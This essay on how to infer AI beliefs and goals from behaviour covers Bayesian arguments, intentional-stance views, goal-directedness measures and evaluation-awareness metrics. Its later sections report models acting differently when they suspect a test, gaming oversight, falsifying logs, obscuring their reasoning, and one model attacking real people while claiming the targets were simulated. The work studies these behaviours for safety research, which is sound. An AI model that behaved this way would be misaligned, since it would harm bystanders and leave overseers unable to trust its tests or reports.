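Bender and Koller suggested that better tests of understanding would include working out what unfamiliar Java code does and answering questions about photographs. Current models routinely do both, so that part of their argument is dated, but better models don't make their warning about observers obsolete. Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to somebody soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might only make the ELIZA effect stronger.

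Rushing finds a common rule in the three criticisms. Under this rule, behavior is no evidence that an AI system has a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system has, or lacks, the ability. The reason is some feature of the system that matters for the ability. This feature was symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for, in Bender and Koller's criticism, and the right kind of internal symbols in Marcus's.

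### Why the rule fails

The rule can't mean that failing a test is always evidence against an ability but passing is never evidence for it. A person's confidence before the test has to equal the average of her possible confidence levels afterward, weighted by the chance of each result. If she starts at 30% and would stay at 30% after a pass, she has to stay at 30% after a failure too.

Rushing therefore reads the rule in another way. Let H be the hypothesis that the system has the ability, E the evidence that it passed the test, and A the claim that it has the feature. Someone who follows the rule accepts four conditions:

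1. Pr(H | E) = Pr(H). On its own, passing is no evidence of the ability.
2. Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | A). If the system is known to have the feature, passing is evidence of the ability.
3. Pr(H | not-E, not-A) < Pr(H | not-A). If the system is known to lack the feature, failing is evidence against the ability.
4. Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | E). If the system has passed, learning that it has the feature makes the ability more likely.

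Each of these sounds reasonable to someone who worries about overattribution. Rushing proves that together they imply

Pr(A | not-E) > Pr(A | E).

Failing the test makes it more likely that the system has the feature than passing does. Symbol grounding would become more likely in a dustbin that doesn't reply to a question and less likely in a student who does.

The proof is short. Assume that every combination of passing or failing with having or lacking the feature is possible. Write a for Pr(A | E) and b for Pr(A | not-E), and give names to the four chances of having the ability:

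- p = Pr(H | E, A)
- q = Pr(H | E, not-A)
- r = Pr(H | not-E, A)
- s = Pr(H | not-E, not-A)

Because passing is no evidence on its own, the ability is equally likely after a pass and after a failure:

ap + (1 − a)q = br + (1 − b)s.

Pr(H | A) is an average of p and r, so condition 2 gives p > r. In the same way, condition 3 gives q > s and condition 4 gives p > q. Now suppose that a were at least as large as b. Since p is larger than q, giving p less weight cannot raise the average, so

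ap + (1 − a)q ≥ bp + (1 − b)q > br + (1 − b)s.

But the two ends of this line are equal. So a must be smaller than b, which is the result.

Some numbers make it easier to see what has gone wrong. Suppose that half of all systems pass and that 30% have the ability, whether they pass or not. Let p = 0.8, r = 0.5, q = 0.2 and s = 0.1. Among systems that pass, 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) must equal 0.3, so a is one sixth, or about 0.17. Among systems that fail, 0.5b + 0.1(1 − b) must equal 0.3, so b is 0.5. In a population of 600 systems, the figures are:

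| | Number of systems | Number with the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, with the feature | 50 | 40 |
| Pass, without the feature | 250 | 50 |
| Fail, with the feature | 150 | 75 |
| Fail, without the feature | 150 | 15 |

The ability is present in 90 of the 300 systems that passed and 90 of the 300 that failed, as the rule requires. But whether or not a system has the feature, it is more likely to have the ability if it passed. The totals can be equal only if the feature is less common among the systems that passed, and here it is a third as common among them as among those that failed.

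This conflicts with what the sceptics believe about causes. They think that the feature helps to produce the ability and that the ability helps to produce the behavior, so passing should be a sign of the feature. Rushing considers giving up each of the other conditions and finds the results no better. Without condition 2, for example, speaking a language coherently could make a person whose words are grounded seem less likely to understand it. A sceptic might also say that the ability is impossible without the feature, so q and s are both zero and condition 3 fails. The problem remains, because ap must then equal br, and p is larger than r, so a is still smaller than b.

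### What remains of the caution

A sceptic could retreat to the claim that passing is evidence, but very weak evidence. Let ε be the small amount by which a pass raises the probability of the ability. It follows that

Pr(H | E) − Pr(H | not-E) = ε / Pr(not-E).

Rushing argues that this leads to a dilemma. If ε is small even compared with the chance of failing, the ability is almost as likely after failing as after passing, and in most cases the strange result about the feature returns. Otherwise, failing must be very rare, and Rushing objects that this would make sophisticated behavior commonplace in the world.

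That is a fair objection for nature as a whole, but it is much weaker for language models, because developers have trained them on text in which people answer the kinds of questions that many tests contain. Suppose that 95% of models would pass some test, that a tester puts the chance of the ability at 30%, and that a pass raises it to 31%. A failure then has to lower it to 11%. She can give little weight to passes and a lot to failures without breaking any rule of probability, and she doesn't have to treat failure as a sign of the ability. This comes close to what Marcus did when he discounted a program's scores and looked at what happened after a small change to the game. So the caution is justified for tests that a model would probably pass anyway, but it is no reason to discount a test that models without the ability would usually fail.

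Rushing's result also doesn't affect a sceptic who is certain that a model lacks some feature and that the ability requires it. No behavior could change her mind, so she doesn't need a rule about evidence. But few people are entitled to be certain of either claim. Rushing recommends that testers consider several theories of what might have caused the behavior, and lower their confidence in the theories that made it surprising. Suppose a tester is 90% confident in a theory on which a model has a 10% chance of passing a difficult test, and 10% confident in a theory on which it has an 80% chance. If the model passes, her confidence in the first theory should fall to about 53%.

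ELIZA shows that a very simple program can give people a strong impression of a mind, so the impression is weak evidence of one. On Rushing's account, behavior can still be strong evidence. But to use it as evidence, a tester has to ask which theories would have led her to expect it, so she is inferring the model's belief from the transcript rather than observing it directly.

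## The view that attributions describe patterns of behaviour

On a third view, to say that a model believes it is being tested is to say that its behaviour fits a certain pattern, much as calling a region dry describes its weather over many years. A climate can't be observed in one afternoon, but it is a pattern in the weather, not a hidden cause of it. Likewise, inferring a belief from a transcript need not mean inferring something hidden inside the model.

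Gilbert Ryle gave the view an early form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he compared many mental words with words like "brittle". A glass can be brittle even if nobody ever drops it, because calling it brittle means roughly that it would shatter if something struck it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. In one of Ryle's examples, a person who believes that the ice is thin skates warily and readily warns other people. On his view, her belief is a disposition to act in these and indefinitely many other ways.

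What a person does depends on both her beliefs and her desires, so Robert Stalnaker defined the two together, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing*. On his account, a person desires an outcome if she has a disposition to do things that would usually produce it if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she has a disposition to do things that would usually get her what she wants if that belief and her others were true.

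Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this view to characters in Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model chooses what each character does. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Without the goal, little connects these conversations. The program also stored a sentence stating the goal, but someone who thinks that goals are dispositions to behave would attribute the goal on the basis of the invitations rather than the stored sentence.

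Claims about abilities can have the same form. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper identifies the model with the mathematical function at its core, and treats the surrounding software and the method of picking words as background conditions. Testers need to specify such conditions for beliefs too, because a disposition may show only in some of them, just as a brittle glass survives a fall when it is wrapped in foam.

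### The intentional stance and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as we might for a rock sliding down a slope. In the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the system will do what its designers built it to do, which is how most people predict what a computer will do. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires.

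A rule of thumb for attributing beliefs is to assume that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on an online AI safety forum, jbkjr (2021) gives the example of people discussing AI in a pub while a football match is on television. Those who care only about AI will form beliefs about the conversation and will probably miss the score. The freight model's input contained the odd supplier names, so if passing a test matters to the model, under this rule we would attribute to it the belief that it may be in a test. We would revise the attribution if the model turned out not to be perfectly rational.

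As jbkjr reports, Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but said people can discern it only by adopting this strategy. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need to think of us as having beliefs, but he thought they would miss something real in what we do if they didn't.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern exists in some data if there is a more economical way to describe the data than listing every item. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. An observer could calculate the state of every cell at every step, but it is much quicker to notice that a shape called a glider is crossing the grid and will carry on until it hits something.

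We can calculate the saving for the freight test. Listing the 100 outcomes one by one as "hold" or "pay" takes 100 bits, or yes-or-no digits. An efficient code gives shorter labels to more common outcomes, so if we know that the payment stayed on hold in 67 of the 100 runs, we need only about 91 bits. If we know that it stayed on hold in 46 of the 50 runs with the cues and 21 of the 50 without them, we need about 69. By Dennett's standard, the effect of the cues is a real pattern despite the exceptions, provided that we can state it in fewer than the 22 bits it saves.

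However, "it holds more payments when the cues are present" gives the same saving without mentioning belief. As with thirst in Miller's rats, the word "believes" is worth using only if it also covers other behaviour, such as the model's answers to questions about testing. If the model answers inconsistently across users or prompts, the saving shrinks. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts such inconsistency as evidence against a model's having real beliefs. Pattern theorists go further, since on their view a model whose behaviour contains no such pattern doesn't have the belief.

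On this view, an attribution differs from an observation because it covers cases that nobody has run. If the model believes that it is being tested, it should react in certain ways to a late reply from the manager or to proof that the suppliers exist, even if no tester ever tries either. An attribution also differs from an ordinary theory because it doesn't claim that any particular thing inside the model causes the behaviour. On Lewis's definition, the model has the belief only if some state has the right causes and effects, whereas a pattern theorist requires only the right actual and possible behaviour.

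The attribution is therefore closest to what Carnap called an empirical law, although one word stands for an open-ended family of such laws. Like an empirical law, it has the weakness of not explaining why the regularity should continue. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point about warnings of dangerous AI in a comment on jbkjr's essay. The warnings concern situations that nobody has yet observed, and Shah thought that any reason to expect the stance to predict well there would have to come from something else, such as details of the mechanism. jbkjr agreed that the stance isn't sufficient for the argument, but said it clarifies what else the argument has to establish.

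### Measuring goals by prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. Given a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, the measure is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues high-value outcomes than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese on the left or the right. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Supposing that the mouse wants cheese doesn't tell us how often it will go the right way, because it might be clumsy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence and, at each level, use the prediction that assumes as little else as possible. For this mouse, the predictions all have the form

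chance of moving towards the cheese = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. When β is 0 the chance is one half, and as β grows the chance approaches 1. The best fit for this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives exactly 0.8. To score a prediction, we take the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

- Supposing that the mouse wants cheese: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50
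- Guessing at random: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that chose by coin toss would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are accidental, but they mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

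If nobody knows what the goal might be, we can search through many utility functions and keep the one that predicts best. This search can produce trivial results, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards it for doing that. To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues measure goals in terms of outcomes, leaving out the system's own actions. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. In the freight test, "holding the payment" is similarly unhelpful as a goal. Testers would need to choose a later outcome, such as a reviewer's approval, and vary which action leads to it.

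Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device reacts to its immediate circumstances according to a table, while an agent takes actions that lead to a goal. They tested this in a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device's table listed a reaction for each combination of its last move and the kind of square in front of it. The agent had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took a shortest path there. Both explanations allowed for mistakes. Starting with equal confidence in each, Orseau and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate

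probability of an agent = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed path if the system is an agent and D is its probability if the system is a device. Their figures imply these odds:

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
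| Moving at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The slow, indirect path is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach, and a system with only simple reactions would be unlikely to reach it. A system that followed the walls was also classified as a device, because the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explained its behaviour better than a desire to avoid walls did.

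*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a related ratio. One version compares how likely a system's way of choosing would be if it were picked at random with how likely it would be if it were made nearly optimal for a random set of rewards. Because all these measures are comparisons, a score can change when the alternative explanation changes, even if the behaviour stays the same.

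### A maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be an objective fact about the system. They begin with awkward variations on the mouse example.

In one example, there is no cheese in the maze. Every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as a perfect cheese-seeker. In another, a stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so its random behaviour is also the best possible behaviour, and we could just as well say that the stone wants cheese. In the last, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so we could say that the mouse wants to reach the black hole.

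MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes the outcome, supposing that it wants the outcome gives us no reason to expect it to go left rather than right. The prediction is then the same as the random guess, so the difference between the two is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in a maze without cheese, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get. The result therefore shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, not that the mouse lacks that goal.

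They are right about this, but it only matters if we treat the score as settling whether the mouse is goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, and they point out that a lack of evidence isn't necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. A hungry mouse in an empty maze can be disposed to seek cheese, just as a glass sitting in a cupboard can be brittle, but we have to put cheese in the maze to find out.

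The black hole case is harder because the answer depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we record only whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, the mouse scores zero. If we also record when it arrives, a mouse that always takes the quicker way can score above zero for a utility function that rewards early arrival. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on choices made by whoever builds the model.

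The stone raises a further problem, since failure to reach a goal may show a lack of ability and not a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model could reach 18 cm if it fully used its abilities, and it actually builds 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm over random choices out of a possible 3 cm. To estimate the 18 cm, Everitt and colleagues first had each model do parts of the task separately. For example, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements. They then simulated the tower it would build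 if it estimated heights equally well during the whole task.

Models tested in early 2025 took fewer measurements of blocks when estimating their heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them.

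Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in principle deal with the stone. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined, and that seems a sensible result when measuring how hard a stone is trying. But the correction applies only to the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, so a low score could come from a competing goal.

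### How finely to specify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection is that the same behaviour fits many goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to secure it for later. We can always add another condition to a description of a goal, and it is often unclear how to tell whether the condition belongs.

For example, in one of their own experiments, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best way to cross a grid beside a cliff when any of three squares counted as the goal. This behaviour scored 16.8 for the goal used to produce it, but about 33.6 for the utility function that predicted it best. The agent always went to the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the actual one did.

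In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a goal square in a grid. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves in those grids were optimal, but 75% of the few wasted moves were towards the key. Perhaps it had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or mistakenly believed that the key was useful. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough and that researchers should also examine a model's internal states.

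A pattern theorist can reply that two descriptions of a goal differ only if they lead to different predictions in some possible situation. If we block the nearest goal square, a traveller with the wider goal will go to another one. If we tell the model plainly that keys are useless, a mistaken belief should disappear but a liking for keys might not. This reply works in principle, but researchers can run only a few of the possible tests.

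Tests become harder to interpret when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Testing a model that suspects it is being tested may be similar, because the model's behaviour may depend on what it expects the testers to conclude.

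### Relative or subjective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the framework somebody uses to model it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that before we can say whether something is an agent, we have to decide where its boundary lies, which variables to consider when asking what caused its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame. If we place no restrictions on goals, a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

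*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But a quantity can be relative without being subjective. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 km/h relative to the platform, and both speeds are objective. The mouse's score is likewise relative to a utility function, a set of outcomes and a comparison with random guessing, but anyone who uses the same three will get 0.19.

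Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it also depends on how confident the observer was beforehand. Evidence reduces this dependence. An observer who initially gave a 1% chance that the system was an agent would give about 90% after watching it go straight to the balloon. But more evidence would not remove the effect of choosing which devices and goals to consider.

The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a rule for converting a goal-directedness score from one set of variables to another. Abel and colleagues also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though they suggest that Dennett's criterion, usefulness for prediction or explanation, might provide one. This seems the most promising approach, since researchers can choose between two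 frames by checking which better predicts runs that neither was fitted to. If several good frames imply that a model is pursuing approval, the claim doesn't depend on one researcher's choices. If only one does, researchers should report the frame with the claim. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of this, because they don't object to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings, provided the assumptions are stated.

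### The lookup table

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It could converse as well as any human being, but Block thought that it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers was the programmers'.

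Nobody could build this machine. If the person had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 30 turns, the list would have to cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument doesn't depend on building the machine, though. If such a machine is conceivable and has no thoughts, then having thoughts can't consist only in behaving in a certain way.

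One reply is that Block's machine does have beliefs. Orseau and colleagues' treatment of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, lends some support to this. One part of AlphaGo can choose good moves from the current board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, yet "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well. Similarly, nobody could predict the answers of Block's machine by reading through 10⁹⁰ conversations, but a person who treated it as having opinions would do quite well. A pattern theorist can add that our intuitions about toasters are a poor guide to a machine larger than the universe.

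That reply is consistent, but many people find it hard to believe. The alternative is to add a condition about how the behaviour is produced. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe versions of Dennett's approach on which being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one only when certain background conditions hold. One such condition could be that the system works out its answers rather than looking them up. This condition excludes Block's machine, but adding it means giving up the claim that only behaviour matters. A tester would then have to know something about a model's workings before attributing a belief to it, and the pattern view would be somewhat closer to Lewis's.

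Testers don't have to settle this to study language models, because even a model with a trillion stored numbers has far too few to list 10⁹⁰ conversations, so it can't be Block's machine. A model could still have memorised a particular test. If the freight model holds the payment only because its training text contained a very similar story, the pattern should disappear when testers replace the payment with a hospital prescription and the manager with a doctor.

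## Situational awareness: what testers record and what they infer

Testers usually report situational awareness as a percentage, which makes it look more like a measurement than other attributions do. They calculate the percentage by counting something in the record, such as correct answers, remarks in a chain of thought, or runs in which the model acted differently. They must then infer what the model knows about its situation, and some tests require many more steps of inference than others.

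### Asking a model about itself

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contains more than 13,000 questions and instructions in seven categories. Some require a model to state facts about itself, and others require it to recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, or work out whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models have since improved so much that the scores are mostly of historical interest.

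Marking the answers takes little judgement, because most questions have a right answer fixed in advance. A high score shows that the model produced true statements about itself, but it may not show situational awareness. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes third-person from first-person understanding. A model may have learned that language models can't see a user's screen, and still tell a user that it can see the error message there. It then has the third-person fact but doesn't apply it to itself. Developers can also train a model to answer "What are you?" correctly, much as they can train it to name the capital of France. Tests that require a model to use a fact about itself are therefore more informative than tests that only require it to state one.

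Wrong answers are ambiguous too. In March 2026, OpenAI published an example in which a version of its o3 model wrongly answered an item from the dataset about whether a question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model may not have known the answer, or it may have known and written something else. OpenAI found that the chain of thought did not directly reveal the reason.

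Answers to questions are less useful for predicting how a model will act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise safety tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Many models now work as agents, with surrounding software that feeds them information and carries out the actions they choose. To predict an agent's conduct from a questionnaire, we have to assume that the answers still hold when the model runs with that software, and that its conduct in some situations predicts its conduct in others.

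Their main example concerns a model that a company is about to replace. In the questionnaire version, the prompt tells the model that it will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will do so. An agent in the same position would receive a stream of messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and gossip about a rival company, along with an email announcing an upgrade to "BigTransforma". None of the messages would state that the agent is the model being replaced or suggest making a copy. The agent would have to work out both for itself, so the questionnaire supplies the knowledge that a test of situational awareness should look for. The questionnaire also allows only a yes or a no, while an agent could do nearly anything a person can do with a computer.

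Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and regard the question as empirical and still open. A later investigation supports them. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

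To attribute a belief to Mythos 5 on this evidence, one has to choose between its reasoning, its answers and its conduct. The question may have led it to consider something it had ignored while working, so that it believed different things in the two settings. Or the remark about simulation may have had little to do with why it attacked. Either way, the answers alone would have misled testers about what the model would do.

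### Asking a model to recognise a test

Joe Needham and colleagues asked a narrower question in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Some came from tests and others from real use, including ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. After each transcript, they added a question asking whether it was an evaluation.

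Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. The testers knew where each transcript came from, so they could check the answers without interpreting them.

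These results show that models can tell tests from real use when asked. Describing this as knowing, as in the title, is a stronger claim. A model might sort transcripts by features such as phrasing and layout, as a spam filter sorts messages. It could do this equally well with somebody else's conversations, and nobody would then say it knew that *it* was being tested. Asking the question also introduces the possibility of a test, which might not have occurred to the model otherwise. The results are therefore evidence that the model has an ability that situational awareness requires, but not that the freight model believed it was being tested before it held the payment.

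A good score may also be less useful outside the experiment. Suppose a model labels 75% of tests as tests, but also labels 25% of real conversations as tests. If half of the conversations it sees are tests, the label is right 75% of the time. If only 100 of every 10,000 conversations are tests, the model labels 75 tests correctly and 2,475 real conversations wrongly, so the label is right only about 3% of the time.

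Tests also become harder to recognise as they become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes an experiment that replayed 54,218 coding tasks OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to a certain point and let GPT-6 Astra continue it, while another model imitated the software tools' replies. A judge model then saw both continuations and had to pick the original. It chose the new one instead 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

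### Counting remarks about testing

Most current figures for evaluation awareness come from chains of thought. In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports much higher rates that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found in its own scenarios. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), gives 96% for Anthropic's newest large model. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) quotes 43% for the same model, from Anthropic's own audits. The table shows how much the counting rules vary.

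| Model and setting | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, AISI's test | considers whether it is being evaluated | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | awareness of a test is linked to a choice the model makes | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort, Apollo's tests | expresses awareness of being evaluated | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra at "xhigh" reasoning effort, Apollo's tests | the same | 41.1% |
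| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks | reasoning shows awareness of being evaluated | 9.6% |
| Several OpenAI models, the original coding work | the same | 0.76% |

"Considers" is a weak condition, because a chain of thought that raised the possibility of a test and then dismissed it would still count. The 96% figure is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 wrote that it might be being tested, but it doesn't measure the share of runs in which the model believed it was.

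It would be a bigger mistake to read it as the share of tests that the model detected. Every run in AISI's experiment was a test, so a model that wrote "this may be a test" in every conversation, including those in real use, would have scored 100%. To rule this out, testers need to know how often the model makes such remarks in real use. The last two rows of the table come closest to providing that rate. The remarks were about 13 times as common in the replayed tasks as in the original work, which suggests that they depend on the situation. But several models did the original work, and GPT-6 Astra may mention testing more often than they do. For this reason, OpenAI regards the judge's 42.6% as the more informative figure.

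Anthropic's figure depends on more judgement by the rater. A model with access to measurements of Mythos 5.2's activations investigated each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier Anthropic models. To give such a score, the judge had to decide that an internal state was present, that it was about testing, and that it affected what Mythos 5.2 did. If the judge was right, these transcripts support a claim about belief and its effects. But the count relies on a theory about Mythos 5.2, so it can't serve as an independent test of that theory.

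OpenAI gives a similar task to a rater model that reads only the chain of thought. The rater looks for "oversight gaming", in which the tested model acts on its reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it, in a way that undermines the point of the test. In one test, the model has to break into a permitted target, and the testers have planted a forbidden one as a trap. OpenAI instructs the rater not to count knowledge of the evaluation in general as knowledge of the trap. The rater also has to decide whether a remark in the chain of thought led to the action. OpenAI calls this judgement "necessarily not causal", because the rater is interpreting a text and has not seen what the model would have done without the remark.

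A model that writes more has more chances to mention testing. GPT-6 Astra's rate in Apollo's tests rose from 41.1% to 50.6% with greater reasoning effort. If such a remark were equally likely at any point in the text, a chain of thought only a third longer would account for the whole increase. But length can't fully explain every increase. OpenAI found that during part of o3's training, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common in a scenario about falsifying logs, while the chains of thought stayed about the same length.

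Some remarks about being tested may be little more than habits of phrasing. When METR tested GPT-5, the model sometimes correctly inferred that it was in an evaluation but attributed it to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had not run it. OpenAI found that its models seemed to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In five scenarios the word appeared more often than "OpenAI". A rater who takes "Redwood" literally would conclude that the model has a false belief about who is testing it, but the word may only mean something like "this is one of those safety scenarios".

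A model's choice of words can also make its remarks about grading hard to find by search. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever was grading it. OpenAI's researchers found these uses only after a lot of reading. A program that counted "test" and "evaluation" would have missed them, and adding "scoreboard" to the count from the beginning would have picked up many references to ordinary scoreboards.

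### Awareness that a model does not write down

One of OpenAI's experiments shows how little a lack of remarks about evaluation proves. A model took a question-and-answer test after being told in the prompt that it was an evaluation. In one version, scoring above a certain threshold would prevent the model's deployment, while in the other, scoring below that threshold would. During training, remarks about evaluation became much more common in the first version but not in the second. The model had the same information about being evaluated in both, so the number of remarks was evidently affected by whether that information gave it something to think about.

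Recent models can also do a lot without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. Noticing that the suppliers' names look invented can't take much working by comparison.

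GPT-6 Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (short fragments of text), GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, the user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and then gave the right answer. These experiments tested what models can do when told to, so they don't show that models hide thoughts about testing on their own initiative.

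Developers could mistake a drop in written reasoning about oversight for progress. In the scenario about falsified logs, the share of o3's runs with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% late in one stage of training to 2.7% in the released model. The share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about oversight, and in March OpenAI was still working on ways to tell which. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. That seems right for any estimate based on unprompted remarks, since Claude Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned being tested but often identified tests when asked.

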